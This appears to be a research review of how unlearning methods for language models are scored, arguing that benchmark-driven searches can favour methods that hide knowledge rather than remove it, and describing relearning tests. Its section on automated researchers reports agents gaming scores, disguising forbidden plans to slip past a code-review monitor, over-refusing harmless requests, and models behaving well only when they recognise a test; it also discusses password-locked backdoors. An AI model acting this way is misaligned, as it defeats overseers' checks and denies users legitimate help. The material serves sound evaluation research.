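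The retrained model loses points for behaving like a model that lacks the knowledge. It gives the true answer a probability of about 0.17, and its own answer shares some words with the true one, as any fluent answer to the same question would. An equally useful model that gave the true answer zero probability, and whose answer shared no words with it, would score about 0.82. Most of the gap between the retrained model and BLADE therefore comes from rewarding outputs that are further from the true answer than those of a model that lacks the knowledge.

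*AI Engram* (2026) uses a better form for one of its measures, the share of words in the answer that exactly match the true one. If E is that share, its rescaled error is

|E(unlearned) − E(retrained)| / |E(original) − E(retrained)|

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The error is 0 when the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and it grows if the model overshoots in either direction. For dangerous knowledge there is usually no retrained model, so chance accuracy has to take its place, as in the corrected version of F above. Either correction stops a search from gaining by overshooting. Neither detects a hiding method that stops at the right value.

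### How researchers already tune unlearning by score

EvoMU is a system that automates the search for an unlearning loss. Batorski and Swoboda have a small language model write candidate losses as computer code. The system trains the target model with each candidate and ranks the results by

½ · usefulness + ½ · forgetting

The search starts with ten candidates, keeps the best five, and has the language model write five variations of each. It then keeps the best three of those and asks for ten variations of each, which makes 65 candidates per run. The language model sees the code, training history and test scores of each candidate it revises.

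A candidate loss can depend on only four log-probabilities, those of the forget and retain answers under the current model and under the original. The search therefore cannot propose a loss that acts on the model's internals. Like gradient ascent and NPO, the candidates can reach a low loss by blocking an answer near the output.

On a TOFU task with ten authors to forget, the winning loss reduced the true answer's probability to about 1% and the word overlap to zero. The model retrained without those authors gave the true answer a probability of 15% and had an overlap of 0.39. If forgetting is scored as the average of the three measures Batorski and Swoboda report, the winner gets 0.99 and the retrained model 0.80. The winner also scores slightly higher on usefulness, 0.65 to 0.62, so the search would discard the retrained model, even though it is the closest thing to a correct answer on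 this benchmark.

The winning loss for WMDP is less new than it looks. It is

1.5 · (log p_forget − log p_forget,original) − (log p_retain − log p_retain,original)

where each log p is the average log-probability of the answers. The terms for the original model are fixed numbers, so they have no effect on training. What remains is Gradient Difference with λ = 1.5. Yet EvoMU's version kept an MMLU score of 53% while reducing biology accuracy to 25%, and the Gradient Difference baseline fell to 26% on MMLU. The difference must come from the weight, the length of training or other settings. In this case the search found better settings for an old idea.

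Batorski and Swoboda ran a relearning test after the search, and the result is some evidence against the worry that searching for the best score will select methods that hide knowledge. They retrained three unlearned models on 20% of the WMDP forget set. The NPO and SimNPO models recovered quickly, while EvoMU's changed little for about 800 steps, although the search had not scored models on resistance to relearning. All three reached similar levels by 1,000 steps. The test had no comparison model that had never learned the material, so the delay could mean that more knowledge was gone or only that the hidden knowledge was harder to recover. Batorski and Swoboda also warn that optimising for benchmarks can give misleading confidence.

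People who design methods by hand also use such searches to choose settings. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tuned each of its TOFU methods with 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Tuning made a large difference. RMU, which earlier papers had ranked poorly on TOFU, came third of the nine methods in the paper's main comparison on that benchmark. Published rankings therefore partly reflect how much effort went into tuning each method.

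Yüce and colleagues tuned for a score that takes little compute and judged the final models by one that takes more. The tuning score is extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set. Extraction strength is the fraction of an answer that the model can complete correctly when given the beginning. They point out a weakness in this measure: a model that recites a whole answer correctly except for the last word gets zero, as if it had forgotten everything.

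For the final evaluation, another language model judged the answers. It rated each model's replies to several rewordings of each question. On the forget set, the model answered with and without examples from the retain set in the prompt, and the reply that revealed the most counted. On the retain set, the average rating counted. With J for the judge's rating, the final score is

FQ = 1 − J_forget(new) / J_forget(original)

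RD = 1 − J_retain(new) / J_retain(original)

UQ = FQ − RD

where any negative value becomes zero. One such evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the judge. At that price, 50 trials of a single method would cost about $9,000, which explains the cheap score.

The two scores sometimes disagreed badly. On the largest TOFU task, with a small Llama model, FUNDIAL and the paper's own method, ATWU, had nearly the same low-compute score (0.712 and 0.717), but their UQ scores were 35.4 and 78.1 out of 100. On the smallest task, a version of gradient ascent called WGA had the highest low-compute score, 0.582, and a UQ of zero. A method that trains refusals had a low-compute score of only 0.432 but the highest UQ, 72.2. These are single runs, and the smallest task covers only two authors, so the exact figures could easily change. But a search that used only the low-compute score would have rated FUNDIAL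 and ATWU almost equally.

On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues also rejected the top-scoring settings for one method because the model had not forgotten enough, and used the second-best settings instead. An automated search will make that correction only if its rules include it.

### How the number of attempts matters

A larger search is more likely to end with a hiding method, even if hiding methods are rare among the proposals. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, suppose 10% of proposals hide the knowledge and 90% remove it. Suppose also that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, that hiding methods score one standard deviation higher on average, and that the proposals are independent.

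Let x be a score, in standard deviations above the average removing method. Among proposals with score x, the odds that a method hides are

(0.1 / 0.9) · e^(x − ½)

At x = 0, about one proposal in 16 hides the knowledge. At x = 2.7, half of them do, and at x = 4 it is nearly four in five. A bigger search has a higher best score, so its winner comes from a range where hiding is more common. The chance that the best of n proposals hides is

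P(n) = ∫ n · 0.1 φ(x − 1) · [0.9 Φ(x) + 0.1 Φ(x − 1)]^(n − 1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. The integrand is the chance that one of the hiding methods scores x and everything else scores less.

| Proposals | Typical best score (x) | Chance that the winner hides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 65 | 2.6 | 48% |
| 150 | 2.9 | 56% |
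| 1,500 | 3.7 | 73% |

If its proposals were independent, a search the size of one EvoMU run would pick a hiding method nearly half the time. But later candidates are variations on earlier winners. If an early winner hides the knowledge, many of its variations probably will too, which could make the search even more likely to pick a hiding method.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If hiding methods had an advantage of only half a standard deviation, the chance that the highest-scoring of 150 proposals hides knowledge would be a little over a quarter. With no advantage, it would stay at 10%. If the scores of removing methods varied more widely than those of hiding methods, a large enough search would favour removal, because the most extreme scores come from the group with the wider spread. An experimenter could estimate these quantities by running relearning tests on a random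 sample of proposals before a large search.

### Noise, leaked test data and hiding

A high score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to hiding, the simplest of which is noise. If a search tests 150 equally good methods that all score near chance on a thousand questions, and their errors are independent, the luckiest will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Retesting the winner on new questions removes this advantage.

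Leaked test data causes a different kind of error, in which a method trains on the questions that later test it and improves its score on those questions but perhaps on no others. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* measured this with a Llama model that had to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The paper compares a narrow evaluation, which tests retained knowledge on the questions used in training, with a wider one that uses new questions. After unlearning with NPO, the model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on the training questions but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about equally close topics. A search that used the narrow evaluation would have recorded a large improvement despite the serious damage.

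Hidden knowledge stays hidden in a new test of the same kind, because topic detectors and blocking neurons can respond to new wordings too. In the same experiment, RMU reduced the share of facts the model revealed under direct questions from 92% to 4%, even though the test used different wordings from the training. Adding questions that described the disaster without naming it raised the share to 80%. Asking a larger number of direct questions would only have confirmed the 4%.

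The experimenter should therefore set aside some questions that aren't used to train or score any method during the search, and test the final winner on them once. This guards against scores inflated by noise or leaked data. To detect hidden knowledge, the experimenter also has to ask questions in a different way or change the model.

In a 2018 paper on Goodhart's law, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated similar cases. They called the effect of noise "regressional", since the highest measurement tends to be one that error has raised. In their "extremal" case, which is closer to hiding, a measure tracks its goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to score well on an imperfect copy of a trusted scoring model. As they optimised harder for the copy, the trusted score first rose and then fell.

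### Damage that the retain test does not measure

Hiding knowledge inflates the forget score, but R can be misleading too. A retain test covers a tiny part of the model's knowledge, and the score doesn't penalize damage elsewhere. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) calls such losses knowledge holes. A hole is a valid, harmless question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

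They looked for holes in two ways. First, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If the forget set explained how to mix two dangerous substances, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. These "adjacent" questions don't depend on which unlearning method the experimenter is testing.

Ko and colleagues then trained another language model by reinforcement learning to write questions that make a particular unlearned model fail. The reward was highest when a question was valid and the unlearned model's answer was gibberish, with extra reward for variety. They kept only the questions with the top reward, removed invalid ones and any that could be answered from the forget set, and thinned out near-duplicates. They call the remaining questions "latent".

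Unlearning with RMU barely lowered a Zephyr model's scores on the standard tests. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its score on a test of easy science questions barely changed. A language model rated the answers to the new questions from 1 to 10. On 105 adjacent questions, the average rating fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest rating. On 75 latent questions, the average fell from 7.7 to 1.0, and 98.7% of the answers got the lowest rating.

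The 98.7% figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because the procedure selected those questions for failure. It shows that such questions exist and that a search can find them. The adjacent questions are better evidence of how common the damage is near the forgotten topic, because nobody chose them by looking at the unlearned model's answers. For the three other methods, which used a different model and forget set, between 32% and 75% of answers to the adjacent questions got the lowest rating.

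RMU's retain score R is 0.98 when measured by MMLU accuracy, but it would be 0.57 if measured by the average rating on adjacent questions. With perfect forgetting, the geometric mean would then fall from 0.99 to 0.76. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports a similar pattern. RMU lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 84%, but accuracy on questions about the Challenger shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster fell from 44% to zero.

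In the study by Ko and colleagues, test data also probably leaked into training. For the three methods other than RMU, the retain set consisted of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All three methods improved the model's TruthfulQA score but worsened its general chat ability. RMU, which didn't train on TruthfulQA, left the score exactly the same.

An obvious repair is to retrain the model on the harmless questions it now answers badly. Ko and colleagues tried this on a model that had stopped giving harmful answers altogether after unlearning with a method called LLMU. They trained it to match the original model's answers to the harmless questions they had found. Its ratings on adjacent questions recovered, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 90%. The retraining questions did not ask for harmful content, so much of the harmful knowledge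 had probably been in the weights all along. A gentler version of the repair kept harmful answers to 10%, but 65.5% of the answers to newly found latent questions still got the lowest rating.

They also tried adding the holes to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model, for three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but in every round a new search for latent questions found another set on which nearly all the answers were bad. The average rating on adjacent questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then to 2.4 and 4.7. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that process images as well as text.

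Ko and colleagues conclude that retain tests should adapt to each unlearned model. An automated search would then have to train a new question-writing model for every candidate, which would take a lot of compute with hundreds of candidates. It would take less to write a large set of questions on adjacent topics once, score every candidate on a random part of it, and save the adaptive test for the few methods near the top. The search could still favor methods that protect only the kinds of knowledge in that set, but this would include knowledge close to the forgotten topic, where MMLU has few questions.

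## What automated researchers do with benchmark scores

In 2026, automated researchers began to beat human researchers on problems where progress has a clear numerical measure. These are AI agents that search for better methods by themselves. Anthropic announced an early case that April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In this experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Anthropic says the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, refined their methods and outperformed human researchers.

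Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, a news report, that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took five days to recover 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could reach with correct training labels. Human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. The agents' work took 800 hours and cost $18,000. This is a secondhand account of a single problem, but it suggests that agents can greatly improve a well-defined score.

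Other agents work on making models behave better. One, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. The most detailed evidence on how agents treat a score comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour.

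### How the August 2026 search worked

Each run began with four agents that surveyed the literature and described existing methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the training program. The program trained a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result to a forum, where the other agents could read it and reuse the code. A run ended when the scores stopped improving, or after 48 hours at most.

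The agents tried to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and a method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero.

The study had several safeguards against meaningless score gains. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Before each training run, a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied answers from a stronger model or had a larger model write the training data. A second monitor checked that the code matched the description in the paper. The agents had to write that description before they saw any results, so they couldn't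 invent a rationale afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, in files that only the evaluator could open. Finally, they audited some methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a difficult situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They chose each audited method from the top of the leaderboard by its result on the hidden benchmark, so Petri is an independent check on that method and the hidden benchmark is not.

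A capability gate disqualified methods that damaged the model, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of instruction-following. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three sets lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, the intervals were wide enough that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Testing the difference between the two models' scores on the same questions would have caught smaller losses.

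### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the score on every failure, although by very different amounts.

| Failure | The unwanted behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
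| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know | 39% |
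| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains when applied to other models that were 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, they improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. These results are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and didn't just learn the quirks of a few tests.

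Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The score came from a Petri audit of the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally well aligned in other respects.

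### Where a higher score stopped meaning a better model

The results depended heavily on the safeguards. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran a team on prompt injection and scored it on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that the full study would have included in the score, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

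However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the full study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. If Chen and colleagues had checked it only on that benchmark, it would have looked like a general solution. Hiding a test prevents agents from training on its questions, but the test can still resemble the visible one closely enough that a narrow method passes both.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks and trained and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's highest-scoring method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

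The jailbreak teams also found the obvious shortcut of refusing more requests of every kind. A gate rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

The same shortcut appeared when twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of safety behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 out of 100, but it and every other submission that scored above 21.6 refused too many harmless requests. The best submission to pass every gate scored 21.6, and it refused nearly as many as the gate allowed. A second run, on a model with 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern. Without the gate on refusals, the search would have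 chosen an over-cautious model both times.

Even among methods that passed the gates, a higher leaderboard score didn't always mean better behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the deception leaderboard. On the Petri audit, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, with the difference between the last two within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement in audit scores had therefore appeared by the middle of the leaderboard.

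With only four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell why. The benchmarks may have run out of useful information, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. The first would be a case of Goodhart's law, but a mild one, because the winning methods were no worse than the middling ones.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the failures, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

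The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea that passed the capability gate closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. For social bias and reward hacking, every human idea scored zero. These zeros may understate how well the human ideas did, because scores are combined with a geometric mean, so an idea that improves most benchmarks but fails to improve one still scores zero.

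The human researchers couldn't test their ideas, see a score or revise anything, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so noise alone would raise it. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence for dividing the work, not as a direct comparison between human and automated researchers. Agents would supply many methods, and people would choose the benchmarks and refine the most promising methods. The agents' language model costs about $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

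Anthropic's own summary reports a larger difference for deception, with automated researchers closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%. The 20% is probably an average over the human ideas, because the best one closed at least 51%.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human proposal to develop in 30 runs, and these ended with about the same scores as 30 runs without one. On jailbreaks, they also gave the five agents in a team five different ideas. The team began with a wider variety of methods, but it disappeared after about 20 attempts.

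### How often the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues had language models read the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and look for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one category.

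Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. But the 2.4% figure covers only detected cheating, and the detectors were Claude models. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. They say that Wen and colleagues' agents cheated too.

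The count also leaves out methods that exploit a weakness in the score without breaking the rules. By this definition, it isn't cheating to make a model refuse everything or to hide knowledge.

### Changing behaviour and removing knowledge

None of the ten failures requires removing knowledge to fix. Jailbreaks and privacy violations come closest, but fixing them only requires the model to stop revealing something. If the model reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the jailbreak problem is solved for people who can only send it text, even though the explanation is still in the weights.

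Suppression is therefore a legitimate solution to these problems. About 19% of the agents' methods included a term that made unwanted words less probable, and many of the jailbreak methods edited the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. In unlearning, both techniques can produce a good score without removing any knowledge.

The difference affects what a new test can show. A fix for sycophancy should stop the model from giving in to users across many situations, so an auditor can invent new situations and check whether the model still gives in. Suppose the winner of a search is equally likely to be a real fix or a shallow one, and that a real fix passes the new test 95% of the time and a shallow one 20%. A pass then raises the probability of a real fix from 50% to 83%. For unlearning, suppose removal and hiding are equally likely and both pass a new set of questions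 95% of the time. A pass leaves the probability of removal at 50%, and further tests of the same kind won't change it.

Code review wouldn't solve the problem. The monitors checked where the training data came from and whether the code matched its description. An agent could submit RMU, describe it accurately and pass both checks, even though RMU often works by scrambling the model's processing of a topic.

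The agents' habits might make them more likely to hide knowledge than remove it. They tended to settle on whatever method dominated the literature. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% used one established approach, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The best-known unlearning methods include RMU, gradient ascent and NPO, so a literature survey would lead the agents to them. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that these methods mostly hide knowledge. However, on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched to a different kind of training when it scored better, so they might also abandon methods that hide knowledge if the score penalised them.

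Chen and colleagues argue that their problems are comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a method works. They contrast these with the hard-to-supervise research discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), where, by their summary, an automated researcher can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass unnoticed. Unlearning resembles the safer problems in that WMDP produces a score without human judgement, but a person still has to decide whether a low score means the knowledge is gone, and an error in that decision could easily go unnoticed.

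### Why the safeguards might still work for unlearning

The August study also gives some reason for hope, because agents that worked on several benchmarks found methods that generalised, while those that worked on one found narrow methods. A more varied set of forgetting tests could likewise expose some ways of hiding knowledge. In the Challenger experiment, for example, RMU would have scored much lower on a geometric mean over direct questions and questions that didn't name the disaster than on direct questions alone.

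The gate against excessive refusal is another encouraging precedent. Chen and colleagues expected that shortcut, measured it directly and disqualified the methods that used it, even those with the highest scores. Hiding knowledge instead of removing it is also a known shortcut, so a search could disqualify methods whose forgotten facts return after brief retraining.

The distinction between behaviour and knowledge isn't absolute. A relearning test still measures behaviour, but only after changing the model's weights. Behavioural fixes can need such tests too, because they may wear off with later training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

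New behavioural tests can also miss the problems they are meant to detect. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, so Chen and colleagues' runs on larger models rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice that it was being evaluated. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. A more realistic test can in principle expose bad behaviour without changing the model, but a more realistic question about Orrenby may not reveal a fact that the model suppresses whenever the town comes up.

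When researchers announced a relearning test in 2024, a reader suggested using it as a benchmark for automated research and asked how worried people should be about Goodhart's law. Nobody answered directly, but the same reader later pointed out that methods such as TAR, which trains against simulated relearning, already do something similar. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that TAR suppresses answers rather than erasing them, which gives some reason to worry. Training against one kind of retraining may teach a model to resist that kind without removing the knowledge.

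### A search aimed directly at unlearning

Batorski and Swoboda's EvoMU, which searches for unlearning losses, provides direct evidence. It is less independent than the agents in the August study, because its language model only writes the losses and a fixed program does everything else. The model has only 4 billion weights, and a search takes 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

The language model's instructions encourage excessive forgetting. They tell it to increase the pressure to forget if the forget scores are too weak and to protect the retain set if usefulness is too low, but they don't tell it to stop when the scores match those of a model that never had the knowledge. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, the winning loss reduced the score for word-for-word reproduction to zero and the score for questions about the books to 7.3. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 on reproduction and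 28.9 on the questions.

On MUSE's news articles, the search had nearly the opposite result. The winner reproduced the text about as much as the retrained model did (18.6 against 20.8) and revealed almost as little about which articles had been in the training data. But it scored 51.2 on questions about the articles, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model, so users could still get much of the knowledge by asking. EvoMU averages its forgetting measures, so good results on reproduction and privacy can make up for a poor one on knowledge.

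The search removed failures that its score could measure. Some early proposals had the sign wrong and trained the model to give the answers it was meant to forget more often, but none of these reached the final round. The evolutionary steps improved on random sampling, although less than one might expect. On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, the best of up to 50 randomly sampled losses roughly matched the existing methods. Five repeated searches on that task ended with similar scores.

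Batorski and Swoboda tested whether a loss found on one benchmark would work on others. They applied the winning loss from the same TOFU task unchanged to WMDP, where it lowered biology accuracy to 33% and kept MMLU at 62%. The loss found for WMDP itself reached 25% and 53%. They see this as evidence against simple overfitting to a benchmark. However, both losses are Gradient Difference, with a forgetting weight of 1.2 for TOFU and 1.5 for WMDP, so the result mainly shows that the search found the same existing method twice. On the Harry Potter task, the transferred loss left the reproduction score at 40, whereas the loss found for that task had reduced it to zero.

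Batorski and Swoboda also used WMDP's biology questions as the forget set and then measured forgetting by accuracy on the same questions. The August study had a rule against this, and Chen and colleagues' monitor would have rejected the method before training. The approach is reasonable for TOFU, where the forget set contains exactly the facts that the model should lose, but WMDP's questions are only a sample of a much larger body of knowledge. A model could learn to avoid the right answers to those questions and keep nearly everything else it knew about dangerous biology.

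The overlap also makes EvoMU's relearning result harder to interpret, because the 20% of the forget set used for retraining came from the same questions. If the score included that 20%, a model that memorised those answers and guessed the rest would rise from 25% to 40% without recovering any other knowledge. Some of the eventual rise in all three models may therefore be new learning. Removal alone also doesn't easily explain why EvoMU's model took so long to recover, since even a model that had never known the answers could have memorised the retraining questions.

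## Testing removal by retraining the model

To avoid the overlap that made EvoMU's relearning result hard to interpret, an experimenter can retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it only on others. Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Earlier relearning tests counted the training steps or examples a model needed to regain its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger objected that nobody knew how many steps would show that the knowledge was gone.

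### Splitting the forgotten facts

The test has four steps:

1. The experimenter collects facts that the original model knows and that the unlearning should have removed. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others.
2. The experimenter splits them at random into a retraining group and a held-out group.
3. The experimenter trains the unlearned model on the retraining group.
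4. The experimenter tests it on the held-out group and compares its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining.

Suppose the retraining group includes the fact that Orrenby holds its market on Thursdays, and the held-out group includes the fact that its town hall has a slate roof. The market day gives no clue about the roof. If the retrained model gets the held-out facts right far more often than chance, the information must already have been in its weights before retraining.

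Retraining can weaken the mechanism that hides the facts, whereas asking more questions would leave it in place. If the same mechanism hides the facts held out of retraining, they return as well.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The method has fully removed the answer if

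I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the knowledge has been removed, the unlearned weights would be the same had Orrenby's town hall had a copper roof instead of a slate one, apart from random variation in training. This definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the mutual information between the weights and the facts is above zero. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because this particular retraining may have failed to bring the facts out.

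### How much Deeb and Roger recovered

Deeb and Roger mainly used an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on false statements. They unlearned with plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had not trained against the format of the test. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. They retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and their main results cover models that had lost no more than 5% of their retain accuracy. They defined

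recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining)

| Facts | Where the model learned them | RMU | Gradient Difference | Random Incorrect Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Original training | Over 88% | Over 88% | Over 88% |
| MMLU, with different subjects in each group | Original training | Over 88% | Over 88% | Over 88% |
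| WMDP, filtered | Original training | Over 88% | Over 88% | Over 88% |
| Random birthdays of invented people | Fine-tuning | High | Under 35% | Under 35% |

Some WMDP questions repeat each other or test a skill, so training a model on one could help it answer another. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on the held-out questions. A model without the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which becomes a recovery rate of 81% after correcting for guessing. The correction lowers the figures somewhat, but most of the knowledge still came back.

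For these methods, entanglement with knowledge they have to keep does not fully explain the failure, since they failed to remove the facts even when they were allowed to damage the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger on the dataset of years until retain accuracy fell to 25%, and held-out accuracy was still high after retraining. When the loss had no retain term, retraining still often recovered the facts.

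The birthdays gave a different result. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate under 35% means an accuracy of at most about 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer may have removed most of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on recently taught facts can overestimate how well a method works, so TOFU results call for caution.

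An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. The result changed when they replaced duplicate names in the dataset, which a peer reviewer had asked about. Roger's summary of the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still says that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any dataset. That claim is out of date for the birthdays but still holds for facts from original training.

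### How hidden facts could escape the test

Retraining a model on some hidden facts can reveal the others only if it also undoes whatever hides those others. Deeb and Roger expect that their test might miss hidden facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of hidden knowledge. They taught a model people's birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half. The facts therefore had to remain in the first half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays but not others. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35% and left retain accuracy at 82%. Retraining quickly raised forget accuracy to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, although Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this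 artificial case represents hiding that arises naturally.

The discussion of Roger's summary included a harder case. A developer could in principle train a model to recall the dangerous facts only when a prompt contains a password, and make it highly resistant to fine-tuning. A tester without the password would not find the facts, even though they were still in the weights. The test therefore depends on it being hard to make a model resist fine-tuning, and Roger argues in the summary that a determined attacker with full access to the weights will usually overcome such resistance.

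The test also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing computer code is hard to split into two parts so that practicing one teaches nothing about the other. For a dangerous ability, recovering the held-out facts can show that some of the knowledge behind it remains, but failing to recover them doesn't rule out the ability.

### Which text the experimenter uses

An experimenter can also retrain a model on text from outside the forget set, which reduces the risk of teaching the answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared retraining on text from the forget set, harmless text from the WMDP retain set, and Wikipedia articles. They tested one Zephyr model unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one they had trained to refuse questions on the dangerous topics.

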